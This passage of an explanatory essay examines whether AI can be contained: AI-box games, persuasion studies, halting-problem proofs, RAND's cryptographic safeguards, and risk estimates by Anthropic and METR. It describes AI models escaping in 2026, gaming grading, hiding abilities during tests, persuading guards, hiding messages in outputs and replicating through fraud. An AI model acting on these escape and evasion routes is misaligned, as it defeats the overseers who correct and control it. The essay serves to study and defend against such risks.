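AI already helps pass on these aims. Claude wrote most of the advice conversations, and in the final step it revised each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The next model's aims therefore depend partly on how well the current model understands and shares them. That is fine if it does, but a failure would be hard to detect.

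A designer AI might also pass on unintended traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. However, the effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. A new architecture would probably prevent this transfer, for good traits as well as bad ones.

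### The AI-box experiments

The other half of cognitive containment protects the overseers' minds. The best-known evidence that it could fail is still Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment from 2002, a role-playing game between an AI and its gatekeeper. The players talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and can't win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type the releasing words in answer to another question. Neither player reveals afterwards what they said.

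Yudkowsky won the first two games, against people who had been sure that no argument would persuade them. He then played three more for larger sums, winning one and losing two. A LessWrong user called Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI and then won two in 2013.

Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were also volunteers with an interest in the subject, who knew that no real AI would get out. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work outside a game. A real gatekeeper could also walk away or ask a colleague.

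In some ways the game is harder for the AI than real life would be. An actual AI could lie about what a button does, and it might have months instead of two hours. The experiments rebut the claim that a sensible person would always say no, but we can't tell from them how often a trained guard would give in to a machine.

### How persuasive is AI?

Controlled studies have far more participants and use real AI. In the largest, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Special training raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, which tended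 to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive.

Changing minds about candidates is harder. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues, about 2,300 Americans talked with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

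In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a study of 1,242 people that was closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because participants had money at stake. Some took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Quiz-takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 68% of the time and with human persuaders, who earned a bonus for succeeding, about 60% of the time. Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on, which suggests that people can get used to an AI's style of persuasion.

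None of this needed a new architecture. Hackenburg's results suggest that an AI that wanted a more persuasive successor could get one by changing how the successor is trained. Latent reasoning would matter in a different way, because a monitor could no longer read a plan to manipulate someone before the AI carried it out.

### Would a trained guard give in?

Shifting a stranger's opinion by a few points is much easier than getting a guard to break a rule. Most people aren't committed to a view on topics like rail subsidies, whereas a guard has an explicit instruction, knows that the AI may be manipulative, and could lose a job by giving in.

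Two studies from 2026 suggest that a model's score on political persuasion, whether high or low, is a poor guide to whether it could persuade someone to release it from containment. In experiments with more than 14,000 people, a team that included Hackenburg tested whether AI could change what people did as well as what they thought. The AI raised the share who signed a real petition by nearly 20 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behaviour. Google DeepMind tested AI manipulation on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the results differed between public policy, finance and health.

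Training may not help guards much. In 2025 Grant Ho and colleagues reported on an eight-month trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system received ten rounds of fake phishing emails. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. People wrote the emails, so the trial didn't test persuasion by an AI. A guard with no other job should do better than busy hospital staff, but many people who oversee AI have other work too.

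The more realistic danger may be a request that looks routine. An AI that asks for its freedom puts the guard on alert, but a tired engineer may approve the two-hundredth routine change of the week if the AI gives a plausible reason for it. Rules that require a second person to check certain changes, using evidence that the AI did not supply, would help against both kinds of request, because they don't depend on one person seeing through a good argument.

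## Must a sufficiently capable AI always escape?

Better engineering could have prevented most of the containment failures of 2026, but some researchers argue that no engineering could contain a sufficiently capable AI. The best-known argument for this view is a mathematical proof in the 2021 paper *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues.

### The proof from the halting problem

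Some computer programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and input. Suppose such a program existed, and call it Halts. Somebody could then write a program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Halts predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. Halts would be wrong about Contrary either way, so Halts can't exist.

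The 2021 proof uses Turing's result to show that no program can recognise every harmful program:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm(R, D) always finishes and always says correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T halts, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
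4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T halts on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Running T and watching it doesn't solve the problem. If T halts, the watcher finds out, but if T is still running after a year, it might halt the next day or never. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, says that people wouldn't know whether the checker was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI, which would make it unusable.

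The proof so far is about programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that such an AI could run any program a computer can run, and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. Checking the AI would then be as hard as checking every possible program.

### What the proof leaves open

Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The second requirement makes the task impossible. Without it, a guard could prevent all harm by blocking everything, with no need to predict anything. A less extreme guard could approve only the programs it can verify as harmless. It could also treat a program as dangerous if the check hasn't finished within a set time, such as an hour. That would make Rahwan's checker usable, though it would sometimes refuse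 harmless programs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge makes a related point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The proof rules out a procedure that works for every program, but developers want to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

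An example from the 2021 paper shows that a particular case can be solvable even when the general problem is not. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, nobody had settled the question even for tiny machines with five internal states, because researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

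CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run arbitrary programs, since developers could build one that can't. This reply is weaker for an AI that designs software or model architectures, because its job is to write and run new programs. Developers can still make every program halt by limiting its running time and memory, but a program can do harm before it reaches those limits.

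*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* extends the argument from Turing and concludes that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, an AI could behave unpredictably without escaping, just as a lottery machine produces unpredictable numbers without leaving the studio.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks exist for other unsolvable problems, and that a checker for harm might at best have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. People already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this experience would carry over to a superintelligence. Even a small error rate could matter for an AI that acts very often. A checker that made one mistake per million decisions would make about one a day if it made a million decisions a day.

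### Would a cautious guard block most useful work?

A guard that refuses whatever it can't verify may refuse most of what people want from an AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites evidence that automated guards already face this trade-off. In one case, programs meant to detect hidden malicious instructions did little better than guessing when the attacker manipulated the context. The researchers who tested them argued that a fixed policy must either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests. Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and objects only to general guarantees.

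How hard it is to contain an AI depends on the task, because some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Suppose an AI has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a 600-digit number. Finding them could be extremely hard, but the guard only has to multiply them to check the answer. There is also only one correct pair, so the AI has almost no freedom to hide a message in it. It could still send one bit by choosing which prime to write first, so the guard should sort them.

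A mathematical proof is a harder case. A program such as Lean can check that the proof is correct, but the same theorem may have many correct proofs, and an AI could encode a message by choosing among them. The guard could avoid this by releasing only the fact that the theorem is true, but mathematicians would then lose the explanation, which is often what they care about most.

For most commercial work, such as business plans, medical recommendations and new chips, no simple calculation can show that the result is good and harmless. Most of the accepted AIChipBench designs that researchers retested had hidden faults. A guard that approved only chips it could fully verify would reject nearly all the complex ones.

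Critics are right that cautious guards make an AI much less useful, but this doesn't make escape inevitable. Somebody has to choose between more safety and more usefulness, and competition between developers pushes that choice towards usefulness.

### Finite machines and self-modification

Turing's proof concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so if it receives no new input, it must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, therefore, the halting problem can be solved for every real machine. This is almost useless in practice, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>2466</sup>.

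*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI to be checkable instead of trying to check an arbitrary AI afterwards. Developers would start with operations proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. The AI would also have to reach a final state within a limited number of steps.

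An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a simpler method that works for any AI that always halts. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every final output then passes the judge, but the AI becomes somewhat less accurate. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee offers no protection if the judge approves a cleverly worded harmful answer.

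Another difficulty is that a designer AI may change over time. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the check may take an impractical amount of computing. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. It concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes.

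The theorem is sound, but the conclusion is too broad, because the theorem covers only kinds of self-modification that can turn a safe system into an unsafe one. Suppose an AI rewrites itself every night, but a separate circuit, which the AI can't alter, allows it to output only "yes" or "no". This limit still holds after every rewrite, and nobody has to examine the new code. A lasting certificate is therefore possible for a limit enforced by something the AI can't modify, but not in general for properties such as honesty, which depend on how the AI itself works.

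The certificate fails if the AI also designs the circuit, because the AI could then change the limit.

### RAND's hypothesis

Containment might rely on limits that apply to any AI, even if we can't predict what a particular AI will do. In 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesized in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They don't expect perfect containment, but they think a superintelligence would still face limits from computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires), information theory (how much a message can reveal) and physics, and that engineers could build safeguards on those limits.

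The method comes from computer security. An engineer starts with building blocks based on mathematics or physics, combines them into protocols, and adds working practices that people can follow. The engineer also specifies exactly what the attacker can do. This approach treats a superintelligence as an extremely capable but not all-powerful attacker.

Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a secret message, and an AI called AIvan that wants to read it. AIvan's assumed abilities grow from finding keys stored on a computer to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a defence each time:

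| Defence | What it is meant to stop | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping keys offline | AIvan finding them on a networked computer | Nobody connecting or copying them |
| Faraday shielding | Radio signals leaking from the equipment | Physics and a well-built shield |
| Post-quantum encryption | Attacks by quantum computers | Certain problems being hard to solve |
| One-time pad | Attacks with any amount of computing | Information theory, and a random key that stays secret |

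Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing or energy and raises the chance that somebody will notice. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope this will give people time to respond.

### How a one-time pad works

A one-time pad encrypts a message by adding a random key of the same length. Suppose Alice's message is HOLD and her random key is QFVI. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, adds each key letter to the matching message letter, and subtracts 26 if the total is over 25. H is 7 and Q is 16, so the first encrypted letter is number 23, X. The whole message becomes XTGL. Bob has the same key and subtracts it to get HOLD back.

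AIvan intercepts XTGL and tries every possible key. The key QFVI gives HOLD, SCCH gives FREE, and each of the other 456,974 four-letter messages also has a key that produces XTGL. All the keys are equally likely, so AIvan learns only the message's length, and greater intelligence can't help because XTGL contains no other information about the message.

Now suppose Alice uses a weaker method that moves every letter forward by the same amount. With a shift of 3, HOLD becomes KROG. AIvan can try all 26 possible shifts, and only HOLD is an ordinary English word. The encrypted message contains the information, and AIvan only has to do the work of finding it.

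Modern encryption is much better than this, but most of it has the same basic weakness. A short key protects a long message, so usually only one key produces a sensible result. The message is safe because nobody knows a practical way to find that key. Post-quantum encryption also relies on assumed difficulty, but it uses problems that mathematicians believe are hard for quantum computers too.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The best-known related open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it can, and if the method were fast in practice, AIvan could break nearly all encryption that uses short keys. If it can't, particular ciphers might still be weak, because a type of problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases a cipher uses.

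The one-time pad avoids this uncertainty but is awkward to use. Alice and Bob need a new random letter of key for every letter they send, and they have to share the key without AIvan seeing it. They must never reuse the key, because AIvan could then subtract one encrypted message from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued duplicate pages of key. The key also has to be truly random, so even this defence depends on some physics. The pad would fail if AIvan could predict the process that generated the letters.

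Secrecy alone doesn't stop AIvan from changing the message. If AIvan knows that Alice sent HOLD, it can replace XTGL with VWZM, and Bob will read FREE. AIvan doesn't need the key, only the difference between the two words. Alice and Bob can prevent this with a separate authentication code, whose security can also rest on information theory if they use a fresh secret key for each message. For containment, authentication may matter more than secrecy, because an AI that could forge an order to release it wouldn't need to read anyone's messages.

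A one-time pad also solves a different problem from boxing an AI. It protects a message between people from an AI outside, whereas a boxed AI has to do something useful for the people around it. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* proposes containing a superintelligence with this level of secrecy. A reader asked how anyone would know the box had worked if no output could leave it. The author replied that a leak would soon become obvious because the AI would dramatically change the world, but that sign would appear only after the AI had escaped.

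### AI's cryptographic discoveries in 2026

AI has recently shown that problems can be easier than people assumed. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on two cryptographic schemes. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use.

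A more serious announcement followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency.

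*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how severe the weaknesses are. Even so, the findings support a distinction within RAND's hypothesis between protections that rely on a problem being hard to solve and those that don't. The first kind can fail because of a discovery, even if the equipment stays the same and its operators make no mistakes. The one-time pad is the second kind. It can fail if people use it badly, but no mathematical discovery can show from the ciphertext XTGL whether Alice wrote HOLD or FREE.

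The HAWK result is also a reason for caution about the third layer in the AIvan example. A "post-quantum" scheme is designed with quantum computers in mind, but another kind of attack may still break it. NIST's standards are still a better choice than the schemes they replace, because they have had years of scrutiny and use different mathematics from the systems with the newly found weaknesses. Their security is well supported, but it hasn't been proven.

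Digital signatures matter for containment because they can prove that a command came from an authorised person. An AI that could forge them might approve its own requests. Signatures that anyone can check with a public key always rely on the assumption that forging them is too hard in practice, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could search for the matching secret key. Overseers who want to avoid that assumption could share secret keys in person or require somebody to throw a physical switch.

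The discoveries also illustrate what a cautious guard could accept. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result, a subtle speed-up, is much harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but experts often still have to judge whether it proves the right thing, as with Hickey's processor.

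### Human guards

The outcome in the AIvan example eventually depends on people, because somebody has to create, carry and protect the keys. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think an AI can't count on persuading these people, and that each attempt risks exposing it. They recommend requiring several people to approve a sensitive action and splitting secrets among them.

Secret-splitting can be as secure as a one-time pad. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. One guard receives a random digit, say 4, and the other receives 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. If the two digits add up to more than 9, only the last digit of the total counts. Either guard's digit alone fits all ten possible secrets equally well, so an AI that persuades one guard to reveal their digit learns nothing about the secret.

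The RAND report concludes that such measures can reliably make AIvan's chance of success "vanishingly small". That conclusion depends on assumptions about the guards. Suppose an AI has to persuade three guards and has an independent 10% chance with each. One attempt then has a 0.1% chance of success. But if failed attempts have no consequences, the AI can keep trying, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts is about 63%.

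Detection changes this result more than adding guards does. If each failed attempt has a 0.2 chance of exposing the AI, and exposure ends its attempts for good, the chance that it ever succeeds is:

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.005

The chance of escape is about one in 200, however patient the AI is. It would be much higher if one argument could persuade all three guards, or if the guards reported an attempt and staff let the system keep running, as OpenAI's staff did after the June alarm. RAND's argument depends on guards who resist persuasion and on people who will stop a system when somebody reports a problem.

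### Criticisms of RAND's approach

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises the RAND report in detail, objecting most strongly to its suggestion that many existing safeguards might be enough against an arbitrarily intelligent AI. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, crossed an air gap. People can open a Faraday cage or hand over a key, and an AI might need very little bandwidth to do harm. Since people have already defeated many of these safeguards, it would be strange to assume that a superintelligence couldn't.

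These examples don't refute the idea of relying on fundamental limits. Stuxnet probably crossed the air gap because somebody carried in a USB drive, not because a signal got through a wall that should have blocked it. But safeguards always depend on how people use them, and a superintelligence would presumably attack the weakest part. The models that escaped in 2026 likewise didn't have to overcome a law of physics or break strong encryption.

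Limiting an AI's bandwidth restricts what it can send, but may not be enough to contain it. An AI that gives 20 yes-or-no answers can send at most 20 bits, which is too few to carry its own weights, however intelligent it is. But if somebody asks whether it is safe to connect the AI to the internet, a single false "yes" could be enough to let it escape.

The critique raises two further objections. First, RAND's method requires engineers to reassess their defences repeatedly, which might take years, and an AI might improve too quickly for that. Second, the method aims to stop an AI when it tries to do harm, so it would have to protect power stations, weapons, water supplies and much else. A laboratory can add safeguards around one contained AI far more easily than a country can protect everything an escaped AI might attack.

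The critic nevertheless sees a large advantage in the idea. If defences of this kind worked, they would also protect people from AIs that a careless developer or a criminal had released, which a secure box in one laboratory can't do. RAND claims only that the idea deserves testing, and the critic mostly agrees.

### Does capability outrun control?

The remaining dispute is about whether people can strengthen control as quickly as AI becomes more capable. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that they can't. He thinks controlling a superintelligence would require people to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that an AI with conflicting goals would be a faster and better strategist than the people trying to control it, and that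 even a well-behaved AI would think too fast and too deeply for people to supervise it meaningfully. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand over more decisions. He concludes that superintelligent AI would absorb power from its owners instead of giving it to them.

Aguirre compares people in this position to the chief executive of a company that operates much faster than its leader. If the company ran fifty times faster, a decision that took the executive one day would feel like a fifty-day delay to the staff, so they would have a strong reason to decide more and more for themselves.

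The comparison is convincing about detailed supervision but less so about simple limits. A slow executive can still refuse to sign, and a machine that stays off until a person turns a key will stay off however fast it could think. But the faster the machine could think, the more people lose by waiting to turn it on. This makes Aguirre's point about competition especially important, since those people may choose to stop requiring the key.

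Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the danger comes from power, the ability to change the world, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. People decide how much access to give an AI, and organisations tend to adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. An AI would usually have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone let it run something critical. They also think that picturing a superintelligence in a box leads people to overlook many ordinary methods of control, such as audits, automatic circuit breakers and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

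A simulation by a researcher at Pfizer gives some support to the idea that access matters more than intelligence. In Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, an agent makes discoveries by choosing ideas and testing them. Its intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea. Otherwise it picks at random, and a fraction *r* of all the ideas are productive. Its chance of choosing a productive one is therefore:

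β + (1 − β)*r*

With *r* = 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 has a 0.91 chance and one with β = 0.1 has a 0.19 chance, so the smarter agent progresses about 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, its advantage rises towards a limit of nine, the ratio of the two β values. In the simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly took 902 units of time to finish in a physical domain with slow tests and 9.4 in a digital one. Adding steps that needed authorisation to the digital domain cut a highly intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

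Some of these results follow from the assumptions. The model assumes that every test takes a fixed time, which excludes an AI that invents a quicker test or replaces an experiment with a calculation. The ceiling also depends on the chosen values of β, and would be 1,000 if the weaker agent had β = 0.0009. The model does show why a required approval can slow a very capable AI so much. An agent that wastes little time elsewhere spends most of its time waiting. Luuk accepts that digital domains, where most AI research takes place, offer much weaker protection.

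The normal-technology view is right that familiar controls, such as limiting each system's access, would have prevented much of the harm in the events of 2026. But the OpenAI case is evidence against relying on organisations to be cautious, since an expert company under competitive pressure didn't fully apply those controls. And if AI can find flaws in well-studied mathematics, some familiar controls that seem reliable may not be.

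The response to the cryptographic findings suggests that work on control can speed up when people give it priority. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to post-quantum cryptography to take several more years, but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and expertise will probably take longer. Until they finish, barriers that depend on the weaker cryptography will be vulnerable to any AI that finds the same flaws.

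## How likely is such an escape, and could it be reversed?

No theorem or law of physics settles whether an AI will escape, so people have to estimate the chance from what they know about particular models. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed estimates, and METR has reviewed them. These estimates cover catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in general, whether or not the AI escapes or designs new hardware or architectures.

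### Why METR judged the risk low

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company has since raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the company's report, written for security specialists.

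Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harmful things unnoticed. Anthropic also considers them very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did have such misalignment, the company thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on the models being unable or unwilling to do serious harm.

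In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were more sceptical. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

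Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Their agreement that the risk was low is therefore fairly weak evidence. Their criticisms deserve more weight, since Anthropic had a veto and no reason to want them published.

### How long can limited capability keep people safe?

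An argument that a model is safe because it isn't yet capable enough to escape applies only to that model, and it gets weaker with each more capable successor. Suppose an escape requires a task that would take a human expert 64 hours, and current models can reliably do four-hour tasks. The length of task they can do would have to double four times. At one doubling every 8 months, that would take 32 months. At one every 4.7 months, the UK AI Security Institute's more recent estimate for cybersecurity, it would take about 19 months.

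Progress may also be uneven. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A new architecture could cause a similar jump. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, so the next jump might come sooner than past experience suggests.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that current AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people from a takeover for now, but accepts that it won't last forever. The argument is plausible for plans with many steps. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 30-step plan, it has about a 21% chance of completing the whole plan. But at 99% per step, the overall chance rises to 74%, so a modest gain in reliability could remove most of the protection. An agent that can retry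 failed steps doesn't need to be as reliable, and the agents that reached Hugging Face had weeks to try different routes.

Once a model is capable of escaping, developers need evidence either that it wouldn't try or that their containment would stop it. Evidence that it wouldn't try is hard to get, partly because models may notice that they are being tested. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026).

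Even a model that behaves the same way in tests and in real use could have a rare tendency to attempt escape that the tests miss. If 10,000 realistic tests produce no escape attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that did a million tasks a week might make 300 attempts a week.

To show that containment would hold, developers could have a strong model attack it, as OpenAI now does, and measure how often the attacks succeed and how quickly anyone notices. But a model might hide its ability during the tests and use it to escape later. Developers would also have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the containment changed.

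Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce far more capable systems.

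Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence. Competitors could then copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could check the conclusions. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators had done a good job. Publication has risks, since details of a company's defences could help an attacker and details of its research could help a competitor. But outsiders can check almost nothing in a bare statement that the risk is "low", and they can't tell from it when the rating will stop being true.

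### What do experts expect?

Forecasts of the chance of an AI takeover range from well under 1% to more than 50%, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

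Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone could agree with them and still think extinction unlikely, because superintelligence is far off or because methods will improve. *The Problem* also quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. One is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. The other, from April 2024, puts the "existential threat" at more than 50%, with no time limit in the quotation.

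Some forecasters expect much slower progress. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. If a takeover requires AI better than any human expert, this capability forecast implies at most about a 20% chance of takeover before 2029, and less if people might keep control of such an AI. Erdil and Christiano may disagree less than they seem to, since some people would call even a 10% chance of takeover high.

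The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found that expert opinion on loss of control varied widely. It concluded that AI systems at the start of 2026 were not capable enough to cause it, though their relevant abilities were improving. The report predates that summer's break-ins and the strongest current models.

Surveys cover more people, but their results can be inconsistent. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question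 probably had a large effect on the answers.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups discussed their reasons for months, but their estimates moved only slightly closer together. Both forecasts predate the events of 2026, which may have changed many respondents' minds.

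None of these figures estimates the chance of an escape through AI-designed hardware or architectures. Such an escape could be more likely than a takeover by any route, because most escapes might not lead to a takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10%, and AI-designed hardware or architectures are essential in a quarter of those cases. The chance of takeover by this route is then 2.5%. If each escape by this route had a one-in-ten chance of leading to takeover, the chance of escape would be about 25%. Nobody has good evidence for either fraction, so we can infer little about the likelihood of this kind of escape from a forecast of takeover.

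### What would an escaped AI need?

In the 2026 break-ins, as the developers describe them, models accessed other organisations' systems while running on machines that their developers or testers controlled, so people could stop the models by shutting down those machines. An AI that had copied its weights elsewhere would be much harder to stop, but it would also have to find its own compute and keep it running.

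*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) considered whether AI agents could copy themselves, earn money and acquire more compute without anyone controlling them. METR found no decisive barrier. It estimated that a 5% share of one common kind of email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Security experts thought that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities. But METR was unsure whether such agents would spread widely, partly because they would have to compete with AIs that people ran legally.

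Models in 2024 could not do all this. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute broke the problem into 20 kinds of task in a test called RepliBench. Given ten attempts, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding on each of 15 kinds. Models could rent computers and copy weights out of simple set-ups, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep their copies running reliably.

Keeping copies running seems to have remained difficult into early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. According to an online summary of the report, the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. Newer models are much better at hacking, which would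 help them get access to machines but would help less with staying hidden for months, paying bills and replacing machines that the owners have switched off.

Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI operating worldwide would depend on: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. A small local copy could survive with just one computer and a wall socket. People could therefore stop an escaped AI from doing much in the world and still not have eliminated it.

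### How would a more efficient architecture help it hide?

An escaped AI with a more efficient architecture would need less hardware. Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each, so it needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory plus some working space. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes, the model needs 16 of them. If a new architecture could do the same work with an eighth of the weights, the model would fit on two accelerators.

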